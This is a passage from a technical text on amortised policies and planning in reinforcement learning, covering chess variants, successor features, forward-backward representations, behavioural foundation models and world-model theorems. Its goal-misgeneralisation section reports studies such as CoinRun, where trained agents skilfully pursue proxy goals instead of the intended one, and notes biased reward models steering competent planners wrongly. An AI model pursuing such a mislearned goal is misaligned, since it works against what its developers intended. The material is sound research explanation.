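Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play full games. It played whoever challenged it on Lichess, human or program. They then held a tournament against five versions of Stockfish, weakened to different degrees, with 100 games between each pair of players.

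| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Share of Lichess players rated below it | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |
| Number of Lichess games | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Average rating of its Lichess opponents | 1572 | 2041 | 1650 |
| Place in the tournament, out of six | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Score in the tournament | 61% | 36% | 15% |

In the tournament, the network played Chess960 worse than ordinary chess, although its Lichess ratings suggest that it plays both equally well. The tournament is the better guide because the opponents were the same programs in both variants and searched in the same way. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people on Lichess also depend on memorised openings, so their play gets worse in Chess960 along with the network's. The ratings are also uncertain. In Chess960, the network won 23% of its games and drew 14% against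 opponents averaging 2041. The standard Elo formula would put its rating near 1,900, so its actual rating of 1571 must depend heavily on how the opponents' strengths were spread.

### Horde, where one side has a new goal

Horde is the only one of these variants that changes the reward function. White has 36 pawns and no king, and wins by checkmate as usual. Black has the normal pieces and wins by capturing everything White has. The network's training data contained no such positions, and when playing Black, the network also had to pursue a goal absent from that data.

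It came last in the tournament, winning 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. The 45 comes from the paper's table of results. The text gives 76 wins as Black, which would suggest that it coped surprisingly well with the new goal, but 76 is the total for both colours and matches the reported score of 15% over 500 games.

The same table shows how the other players did with each colour:

| Player | Wins as White (of 250) | Wins as Black (of 250) |
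|---|---|---|
| Engine, level 4 (strongest) | 208 | 231 |
| Engine, level 3 | 167 | 211 |
| Engine, level 2 | 100 | 156 |
| Engine, level 1 | 77 | 141 |
| Engine, level 0 | 40 | 93 |
| Network | 31 | 45 |

Every player won more often as Black, so the network's better record with that colour is little evidence of how well it handled the new goal. But playing Black multiplied each engine's odds of winning by between 2.5 and 3.1, and the network's by only about 1.6, as one would expect if the unfamiliar goal reduced the network's advantage as Black. However, the network won so few games that chance could explain much of the difference. It also had trouble with the positions themselves, since about 3% of its moves as Black and 5% as White were illegal.

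Horde also changes the reward function only mildly. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess, and Mészáros and colleagues observed that the network kept capturing them when it played Black in Horde. A policy can do fairly well under a new reward function if both reward functions favour the same intermediate steps. A stricter experiment would keep the normal starting position and change only what counts as winning.

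### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also behave as though it had a different reward function when the reward function has not changed. Suppose the robot is rewarded for reaching a coin in the corridor, and the coin lies in cell 0 throughout training. "Go to the coin" and "go left" then earn the same return. If the owner later moves the coin to cell 6, a robot that learned to go left will walk away from it.

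Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in trained networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a route. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

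In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. An agent that gets stuck or runs into enemies shows a failure of capability instead. A formal test separates the two by comparing how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some reward function with how well it fits an arbitrary fixed policy. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got lost elsewhere.

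Their other experiments show how many kinds of shortcut an agent can learn:

- An agent that always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. It still relied on location when the cheese varied within a small region during training, although location was no longer a perfect guide.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
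- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up one key. It trained in mazes with few keys, and when keys were plentiful it went out of its way to collect more than it could use.

The policy and its value estimate can learn different shortcuts. In CoinRun, the learned value was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence did not noticeably change it. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials, although its value estimate was higher beside the wall.

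These failures follow from ambiguity in training. Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction that Amin and Singh drew in 2016 for inferring rewards from behaviour. Some reward functions always favour the same policies, as when one is a rescaled version of another, so confusing them is harmless. Others coincide only in the situations observed so far. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation, a process that guarantees only good performance in training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one. If the objectives diverge strongly in other situations, that agent will do very badly by the intended objective. The proof shows that training can produce such an agent, but not how likely it is to do so.

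More varied training can remove the ambiguity. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. But training that maximises the average return barely penalises failures in rare cases. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, ignoring it there lowers the average return by at most a thousandth. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising the largest *regret* instead, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own. An agent that ignores the coin has a large regret in that one level, however rare it is. The paper proves that training which comes close enough to this objective rules out goal misgeneralisation, whereas nearly maximising the average return does not. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more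 robust than ordinary random variation of the levels, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest regret.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralisation, which it distinguishes from goal misspecification, where the developers' stated goal was an imperfect stand-in for what they wanted. Replacing the reward function would correct a misspecified goal in a planner, but it would not fix the CoinRun agent, because that agent's reward function was already right.

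### How much retraining saves

The network that computes a policy often contains much that is useful for other reward functions, even though the policy itself may fit only one. The CoinRun agent, for example, could still jump over obstacles when it was heading for the wrong place. Developers who want it to collect something else can keep those skills and train the network further on the new reward function, a process called *fine-tuning*. In the break-even formula, the computation for fine-tuning then replaces the computation for full training. If fine-tuning takes a tenth of the computation, the policy needs only a tenth as many uses to break even.

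In the corridor, value iteration takes five sweeps to find the values for reward B when it starts from zeros, but only three when it starts from the finished table for reward A, partly because cell 3 happens to have the same value in both tasks. Starting from the old table can also be slower. If the new reward function gives just 0.1 for entering cell 6 and nothing for anything else, starting from zeros still takes five sweeps, but starting from the old table takes 25, because the old values are far too high and shrink by only a tenth per sweep.

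Old values can mislead a learner because they act like extra rewards. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial action values come from a potential makes the same updates as a learner that receives the matching shaping rewards. So if the robot starts Q-learning for reward B with the old value of each cell as its first estimate, it learns exactly as if it had started from zero and received bonuses for moving towards cell 0. These bonuses don't change which policy is optimal, but they can slow the search for it.

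Fine-tuning can also leave part of the old goal in place. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, for a total of 108 agents. To measure the agents' preferences, they placed each one in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs.

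The agents' choices in these tests were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score, the scores correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. After the second stage, agents still valued features of their first goal, even those that had no part in the second goal. If the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's colour. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

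Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, but Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The shortcut an agent learns evidently depends on details of the network and the task. But Brown and Young predicted their agents' preferences from their training history, using a model with only a few adjustable numbers.

The experiment used small networks in simple mazes, and each stage lasted 3 million steps, so it does not show how little retraining would have been enough. It does show that good performance on a new reward function is weak evidence that the old goal has gone. A planner that searches to the end of the task doesn't have this problem, because it keeps nothing of the old reward function once the new one replaces it. Other designs are meant to keep this advantage without a full search. *Successor features*, for example, store how often a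 policy will encounter each feature of the environment, so new rewards for those features immediately give new values.

### Reward-specific parts of a planner

Most practical planners don't search to the end of the task, however, and the shortcuts they use can depend on the reward function as much as a policy does. Suppose the corridor planner looks only two moves ahead from cell 3 and uses the table for reward A to rate the cells it reaches. Its owner then switches the reward function to B but forgets to update the table. Moving two steps left reaches cell 1 and scores $0.81 \times 1 = 0.81$, while moving two steps right reaches cell 5 and scores $0.81 \times 0.656 \approx 0.53$. The planner wrongly goes left, even though its reward function is correct. If it searched three moves ahead, it would reach cell 6 and choose correctly.

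AlphaZero has the same weakness on a larger scale. If the definition of a win changed, its network's move probabilities and estimates of who will win would be out of date, and the search would correct them only where it reached the end of a game.

Ordinary Stockfish can't play the chess variant Horde because it can only play for checkmate. Mészáros and colleagues had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version with built-in support for chess variants. In principle, a planner can use any reward function, but a particular program can use only those its programmers allowed for.

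A learned world model can be just as specialised. Some developers train a *value-equivalent* model, which predicts only rewards and values, because planning for the current task requires nothing else. A warehouse robot that earns the same reward for every parcel could have a value-equivalent model that ignores the parcels' colours. If its owner then wants only the red parcels, the robot can't plan for this because its model doesn't represent colour. A model that predicts everything the robot observes would avoid the problem, but it takes more training, some of which goes towards details that may never matter.

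The ability to pursue any reward function is only as useful as the reward function is accurate. When developers can't write one down, they often train a reward model from examples, and that model may itself generalise badly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better world model would normally make a planner more competent in new situations, but can lead to worse outcomes if the reward model is systematically biased, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

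## Policies that take the goal as an input, and what they cost

The simplest way to prepare the corridor robot for a change of reward function is to train one table for reward A and another for reward B, and let the owner switch between them. With $K$ reward functions, the owner has to train $K$ tables, and each table saves computation only if the robot uses it more than the break-even number of times.

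The encoder in the earlier example broke even after about 450 uses. Suppose a policy trained for one reward function breaks even at the same point, and its owner expects 10,000 uses in total. If those uses are spread evenly over 10 reward functions, each policy gets 1,000 uses, and training all ten takes less computation than planning every time. With 50 reward functions, each policy would get only 200 uses, so planning every time would take less computation. If the uses are uneven, the owner can train policies for the common reward functions and plan for the rare ones.

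Alternatively, the owner can train a single *goal-conditioned policy*, which receives a description of the goal or reward function as an input along with the state. All 10,000 uses then count towards one break-even number. Covering many goals takes more training, but the policy still saves computation compared with planning if its training takes less than about 22 times as much as training for one reward function (10,000 divided by 450). This holds whether the uses cover 50 reward functions or 5,000. With only ten reward functions, the policy would also have to take less computation to train than ten separate policies.

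### Universal value functions

In the corridor, one short rule gives the optimal value for every goal. If the robot is in cell $s$ and gets a reward of 1 for entering cell $g$, which ends the episode, the optimal value is $0.9^{|s-g|-1}$. A table of these values for all starting cells and goals would need 30 entries. A network that learned the rule would also give correct values for combinations of cell and goal that were not in its training data.

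Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained networks to find such regularities. A universal value function $V(s,g;\theta)$ takes both a state and a goal as inputs. Nearby goals usually have similar values, just as nearby states do, so the network can learn about one goal from experience with another. Schaul and colleagues trained it in two stages:

1. They arranged known values in a grid with one row for each state and one column for each goal. They then looked for a short list of numbers for each row and each column, such that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results came close to the value in the grid.
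2. They trained one network to predict a state's list from a description of the state, and another to predict a goal's list from a description of the goal.

This was about ten times faster than training on the values directly. In a small grid world with deadly lava, lists of seven numbers were enough for 90% policy quality, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal. The networks trained on half of the possible goals also worked usefully on the other half. In a world of four rooms, a network trained on goals in three of them could guide an agent to goals in the fourth. The fourth room's cells had already appeared in training as states, and the network could use what it had learned about them because it represented states and goals in the same way.

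Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that a universal value function is more complex than an ordinary one and may need a larger network. Most of their experiments also used a limited kind of goal, a single state to reach. Many tasks can't be described that way. An agent that must walk fast while using little energy, for example, gains or loses reward at every step. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), policies trained to reach goal states do not reliably generalise to reward functions like this.

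### Successor features

To handle other reward functions, an agent can store what will happen under a policy separately from how much each event is worth. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the *successor representation*, a table $M_\pi(s,s')$ of how often an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ will be in state $s'$, with later visits discounted. The value of the policy is then a weighted sum of rewards:

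$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} M_\pi(s,s')\,R(s')$$

where $R(s')$ is the reward for the move that the policy makes in $s'$.

If the robot starts in cell 3 and always goes left, it reaches cell 2 after one move and cell 1 after two. Its row of the table therefore contains 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for cells 3, 2 and 1, and 0 for cells 4 and 5. Reward A gives 1 for the move out of cell 1, so the value is 0.81. If the owner now subtracts 0.5 from the reward for every move out of cell 2, the new value is $0.81 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.36$. The robot can calculate this without searching or retraining.

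A table with an entry for every pair of states is impossible in a large problem. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with a limited number of *features*, each of which measures something about a move. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w$$

Here $\phi$ (phi) is the list of features, $w$ is the list of weights that defines the task, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The *successor features* $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ (psi) are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. The action value for any weights is then

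$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

In the corridor, let the features be "enters cell 0" and "enters cell 6", each worth 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise. Reward A has the weights (1, 0) and reward B has (0, 1). For cell 3, the successor features are:

| Stored policy | $\psi$ for left | $\psi$ for right | Left under B | Right under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | (0.81, 0) | (0.656, 0) | 0 | 0 |
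| Always go right | (0, 0.656) | (0, 0.81) | 0.656 | 0.81 |

If the robot stores only the left-going policy, both actions score 0 under reward B, because a robot following that policy always turns round and leaves through cell 0. The scores are correct, but they don't help the robot choose. Successor features evaluate an old policy under a new reward function, and that policy may not be useful for the new task.

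With both policies stored, going right scores 0.81 and the robot makes the right choice. The rule it uses is *generalised policy improvement*. For each action, it takes the highest score from any stored policy, and then it picks the action with the highest result:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good in every state as the best stored policy, and it can be better than all of them. Suppose the new task gives a reward of −1 for entering either end, so the robot should stay in the corridor forever. Both stored policies walk into an end and return −0.81 from cell 3. The right-going policy would take longest to reach an end from cell 1, so the combined policy goes right in cell 1 and left in cell 2. The robot therefore steps back and forth between the two cells and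 never receives the penalty, so its return is 0.

### The error bound and the number of stored policies

Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the combined policy can lose. Let the new task have weights $w$, and let the agent store optimal policies for tasks with weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ The loss compared with the new task's optimal policy is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \varepsilon\Big)$$

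where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest possible length of the feature list and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the stored action values. The loss is therefore small if the agent has already solved a task with similar weights.

The bound is usually very loose. In the corridor, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\phi_{\max}$ is 1, so to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the agent would need a stored task within 0.005 of every possible $w$. If both weights range from 0 to 1, a regular grid of such tasks needs about 20,000 policies, or about five million with a third feature. Yet the two policies in the table above are enough for every pair of weights in that range, since the best behaviour is always to walk straight to one end. The number of policies an agent needs in practice depends on how many different kinds of behaviour the tasks require.

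Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 250 tasks in a simulated four-room world. The agent collected objects of three kinds, and the rewards for each kind changed at random every 20,000 moves. Successor features earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method that also reused old policies, and that method earned roughly twice the return of ordinary Q-learning.

They also trained a simulated robot arm to reach four targets and tested it on eight others. On the training targets, the arm quickly came close to optimal performance, measured against networks trained separately for each target. It also improved on the test targets, for which it had no specialised policy. However, its designers had prepared it for the test tasks by using the distances to all twelve targets as its features.

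This choice of features is the main weakness of the method. If the owner rewarded the corridor robot for entering cell 2, neither feature would register it, so no weights could describe the task. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to tasks that the features cannot express exactly, but they are of little use if the features leave out most of the reward.

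*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) tested many ways of learning features and found only one that worked reliably, based on functions that vary smoothly along the paths an agent can take. Although coordinates describe a position completely, they were a poor choice of features because a weighted sum of them can express "further right is better" but not "stay near the middle".

### Forward-backward representations

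Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed learning the features and the policies together, without any reward function. Their method trains two networks on records of how actions change the state. A list of $d$ numbers, $z$, selects one policy $\pi_z$ from a large family. The forward network $F(s,a,z)$ summarises where the agent will go after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi_z$. The backward network $B(s',a')$ summarises how an agent can get to state $s'$ and take action $a'$ there. Each network also outputs a list of $d$ numbers.

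Training adjusts the networks so that

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a') \approx \big[F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s',a')\big]\,\rho(s',a')$$

The left side is the discounted number of times the agent will take action $a'$ in state $s'$, much as in Dayan's table. On the right, $\rho$ is how often that pair of state and action occurs in the training data. When a user supplies a reward function $r$, the agent averages the backward network's output over the training data, weighted by the reward:

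$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\big[r(s,a)\,B(s,a)\big]$$

It then acts according to

$$\pi_{z_r}(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z_r)\cdot z_r$$

Multiplying the rewards by the discounted visits and summing the products gives $F(s,a,z_r)\cdot z_r$, which is the action value of policy $\pi_{z_r}$ under reward function $r$. The policy therefore always picks the action with the highest value according to its own action values. Those values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, so the policy is optimal.

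With perfect training, this holds for every bounded reward function. If the approximation is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on average for every starting state and action, the loss is at most $3\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest reward, or $30\varepsilon$ times when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that a perfect result requires lists whose length $d$ is at least the number of states times the number of actions. The corridor needs ten numbers, one for each action in each cell. The backward network could give each action in each cell its own place in the list, and $z_r$ would be the complete list of rewards, weighted by how often each move occurs in the data. Nobody could store such a list for the robot arm with $10^{20}$ states, and in a continuous world the list would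 be infinitely long.

Shorter lists lose information about the reward function. Zheng and colleagues prove that for any $d$ below the minimum, there are reward functions for which the error in the optimal action values is arbitrarily large. Larger networks don't help, because the limit comes from the length of the list that connects them. Touati and Ollivier found that lists of about 100 numbers were enough for navigation, though the agent tended to blur rewards that were close together. They also note that the method may not give the best performance on any particular reward function. If the designer knows that rewards will depend only on the agent's position, for example, the backward network can leave out everything else, which makes better use of the list.

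### One step of improvement from a random policy

Training is also difficult because the forward network predicts what the policies will do, while the policies use the forward network to choose their actions. The forward network's target therefore changes as it learns. Zheng and colleagues could not show that the usual training method settles on the right answer, and in small tests it sometimes did not.

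One proposal is to learn the representations for one fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and then improve that policy by a single step for each new reward function. In small tests, the error was 100,000 times smaller than with the original method. Across ten simulated control domains, performance on new reward functions rose by 24% on average.

One step is enough for the corridor robot if it stores the policy of tossing a coin at every cell, because random behaviour reaches both ends. With only the left-going policy, the robot could not improve on it in cell 3. Under reward B, going right from cell 3 and then tossing the coin scores about 0.38, while going left first scores about 0.13. Under reward A, the scores are reversed. This single random policy therefore leads the robot to the correct end for both reward functions.

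A random policy would be a worse basis for tasks that need precise behaviour later. An agent that assumed it would move at random after its next step would expect to fall off a narrow bridge, so it would choose a longer route even if it could cross safely.

### Behavioural foundation models

Researchers call an agent a *behavioural foundation model* if it trains on data without rewards and can then act well under many reward functions *zero-shot*, meaning without further learning or planning. The name comes from large language models, which are also trained once and then used for many tasks.

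*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* compared forward-backward representations with many versions of successor features and found that the forward-backward method performed best overall, at a level the paper calls reasonable. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) applied the method to a simulated humanoid. The model also learned from recordings of human movement, which kept its policies close to the way people move. It could imitate a movement, reach a pose or maximise a reward function without retraining.

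The humanoid moved more like a human than agents that only maximise reward. It struggled with tasks unlike the recordings, especially movements on the ground, and sometimes fell or stood up unnaturally. It sensed only its own body, so it could not find its way around a room or handle objects. The paper suggests that adding these abilities might require planning or fast learning at run time, which would make the agent semi-amortised.

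Most recent gains, such as the 24% improvement that Zheng and colleagues report, are relative to earlier zero-shot methods, so they don't show how far a zero-shot model falls short of an agent trained for a single reward function. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) also starts from successor features and forward-backward representations, which it ranks as the best zero-shot methods because they perform well and add very little computation at run time. It tries to improve them by changing which tasks the model trains on.

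The choice of practice tasks matters because the context $x$ now includes the reward function, so the training distribution $p(x)$ has to specify how often each reward function occurs. Developers of general agents usually don't know these frequencies. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) observes that most zero-shot methods therefore don't train for performance on later tasks. The paper shows how to train for it under an assumed distribution, such as one in which the reward at every state is independent random noise. But few tasks that people want done have rewards like this, and a policy with limited capacity does better if it uses that capacity for likely tasks.

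Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained a network to predict its own internal description of the next state. Used alone, this training made the features in that description too similar to one another, so they could express fewer reward functions. Adding a penalty for similarity let the method match or beat more complicated methods. The model was still close to optimal only for reward functions that a weighted sum of its features could express.

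### Telling the agent what the reward is

A zero-shot agent still needs the right input for each new task. If the user has a formula for the reward, the agent can apply it to stored data and calculate $z$. The usual method, least squares, finds the weighted sum of features that comes closest to the reward across the data. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee the best available policy. One reason is that the weighted sum may not match the reward exactly. Another is that the policy visits different states from those in the data, so a close match in places the agent never goes can hide a large error near its goal. The paper's alternative method improves performance substantially and adds almost no computation.

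If the agent can only observe the reward, such as a customer's rating, it has to explore before it can calculate $z$. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) treats this exploration as a choice among the policies the model already contains. At each step the agent chooses one, observes the reward and updates its estimate of which policy is best. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, used a similar approach, favouring policies whose reward might be high, and identified new reward functions within a handful of episodes. Training from scratch would take far longer, but a break-even calculation should include these episodes for every new task.

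### How much data every reward function requires

The methods above learn from existing data, and somebody has to collect it. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues worked out how much an agent must explore if it is given the reward function only afterwards (*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). They assume a finite number of states $S$ and actions $A$, episodes of fixed length $H$, and rewards between 0 and 1. After exploring, the agent must be able to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum for any reward function, without collecting more data.

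Their algorithm works in four steps:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, it invents a reward for being in that state at that step, and uses a standard learning method to find policies that get there.
2. It follows these policies at random and records what happens.
3. It uses the records to estimate the transition probabilities.
4. When a reward function arrives, it plans with the estimated probabilities.

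Some states are almost impossible to reach, so the agent can't collect much data about them. The algorithm ignores these states because they hardly affect the return of any policy.

Ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, the number of episodes compares as follows:

| Task | Episodes |
|---|---|
| One reward function, known in advance | on the order of $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ |
| Every reward function, minimum for any method | on the order of $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ |
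| Every reward function, sufficient for Jin and colleagues' algorithm | on the order of $S^2AH^5/\epsilon^2$ |

Preparing for every reward function takes about $S$ times as much data as preparing for one. An agent that knows the reward function only has to estimate average values, so a modest sample is enough, as it was for Kearns and colleagues' planner. If the reward function arrives later, it could assign reward to exactly the states whose probabilities the agent has misjudged. The agent then needs an accurate probability for each possible next state, so the sample must grow with the number of such states.

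Exploring separately for each of $K$ reward functions would take about $K$ times as much data as exploring for one. Exploring once for all of them therefore takes less data when $K$ is greater than about $S$, ignoring powers of $H$. In the corridor, which has five cells, exploring once would take less data if there were more than five reward functions.

Preparing for a limited list of reward functions requires less data than preparing for all of them, according to results that *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reviews. Jin and colleagues had left this question open. For $N$ reward functions, the data need to grow only with the logarithm of $N$, so preparing for 1,000 takes about three times as much as preparing for 10. The extra factor of $S$ comes from preparing for every possible reward function, useful or not.

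How much extra data an agent needs when it explores without knowing the reward also depends on the structure of the environment. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that, in terms of data, learning without the reward is no harder than learning with it in linear Markov decision processes, where transitions and rewards are weighted sums of known features. These results don't measure computation. After exploring, Jin and colleagues' agent has a world model but still has to plan for each reward function, so a developer who wants an amortised policy needs further computation to train it.

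### The world model in a general agent's policy

The previous section showed that "always go left" reveals almost nothing about how the corridor works. A policy that covers many goals reveals much more. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, anyone who can query its policy can recover the transition probabilities of its environment.

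The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities don't change.
- The agent observes the state completely and can get from every state to every other.
- The agent follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an input.
- A goal can consist of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, or offer a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

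The proof uses choices between two goals. Suppose the robot's motor sometimes fails, and the owner wants to know how often. In a simplified version of the method, the owner asks the robot to achieve either more than 60 successes in its next 100 attempts to move left, or at most 60. The robot has to show by its first action which goal it is pursuing. A competent robot picks the likelier one. The owner repeats the question with other numbers to find where the robot's choice switches. If it switches at about 70, the motor works about 70% of the time.

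The error in each recovered probability $P$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 51 sub-goals, a transition probability of 0.5 can be recovered from it with an error of at most about 0.1. With 5,001 sub-goals, the limit falls to about 0.01. Rare transitions are harder to recover. When $P$ is 0.01, the limit with 51 sub-goals is 0.02, twice the probability. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense while encoding little information about rare events.

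Richens and colleagues prove that an agent needs a world model only when it has to combine several steps. If an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its policy places no useful bounds on the environment's transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

Real agents rarely meet a standard that applies to every goal. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover the transition probabilities, though the environment was tiny. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*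 (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, and to less general agents.

### Having a model without planning with it

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, because any agent that generalises to long tasks must have learned a model of its world. They note that the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

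A very large table could meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose a designer computes the best action for every state and goal in a small world, stores the answers in a robot that only looks them up, and deletes the world model. The owner can still recover the transition probabilities by asking the robot which actions it would take for different goals. That information is spread over many table entries, and no part of the robot predicts the next state. A planner with the same policy would give the same answers, so the owner can't tell from them whether the robot uses a table or a planner. Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it searches, as in the experiments on networks that play chess and Sokoban.

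The theorem implies that a goal-conditioned policy that works for enough long goals must contain at least as much information about the environment as a world model of matching accuracy. An amortised policy must therefore still learn how the environment behaves. Amortisation only replaces search at run time with answers computed in advance, and those answers may take up far more space than the model, as in the tasks that Dong and colleagues constructed.

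Developers could also give the model recovered from an amortised agent to a planner, which could then pursue reward functions that the policy handles badly. Richens and colleagues suggest using the model to check whether an agent's plans are safe. Recovering the model in a large environment would require a practical way to query the agent, because each of an enormous number of transitions needs its own set of goals. Nobody has shown such a method at scale.

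### Prompts as goals

A language model that follows instructions is also a goal-conditioned policy. The state is the text so far, each action adds the next word or piece of a word, and the prompt describes the goal. The model's parameters stay the same across tasks. Conversely, Zheng and colleagues describe the rewards given to a behavioural foundation model as a prompt, and *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) likewise describes choosing $z$ as prompting a policy.

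A prompt can state the goal in an instruction such as "translate this into French", which corresponds to a reward function that the user specifies. It can also give a few solved examples, which correspond to samples of the reward, and the agent has to work out the task from them. A user could also explain the rules of Horde to a language model, but the ChessBench network has no input for rules.

Forward-backward representations come with a guarantee that prompted language models lack. Touati and Ollivier's formula converts a reward function into the $z$ of its optimal policy if training was perfect, but no formula converts a reward function into a prompt that makes a language model maximise it. The model has learned from data how people's instructions relate to suitable answers, so its response to an unusual goal depends on how well what it learned generalises. Instructions in words also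 leave out details. "Write a short summary", for example, doesn't specify how much to penalise each extra sentence.

The theorem on world models doesn't directly apply to language models either. It assumes a fully observed environment in which every state can be reached from every other, and a conversation is not such an environment. Nobody has shown that a language model meets the required success rate on all sufficiently deep goals. Richens and colleagues still argue that training on many tasks could lead language models to learn implicit world models, which might help explain abilities that their developers did not train for.

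A prompted language model spreads its training compute over many goals, as any goal-conditioned policy does, but the number of goals is enormous. Training a separate policy for a task that comes up ten times would use more compute than it saved. A user can instead write a prompt for that task in a minute, because the same trained model serves everyone else's tasks too. If the model writes a long chain of thought for each answer, its compute per use rises towards that of a planner, and the saving shrinks.

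## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Jin and colleagues' agent needed so much data because it had to be ready for every possible reward function, useful or not. The no-free-lunch theorems cover the same extreme case, in which a method must handle every possible problem, including those nobody will ever need to solve. Some of these theorems concern search and others concern learning from examples, and they rest on different assumptions.

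### Three points and eight functions

Suppose a search method is looking for a 1 among three points, each of which has the value 0 or 1. It can look up the value of any point but has no other information. There are $2^3 = 8$ possible functions, each of which can be written as three digits. For example, 010 is the function with a 1 at the second point only.

Two methods each look up two points. The plain method always looks up point 1 and then point 2. The branching method looks up point 3 first, then point 1 if the value at point 3 is 0, or point 2 if it is 1.

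| Function | Values the plain method finds | Values the branching method finds |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 001 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 010 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 011 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 100 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 101 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 110 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 111 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

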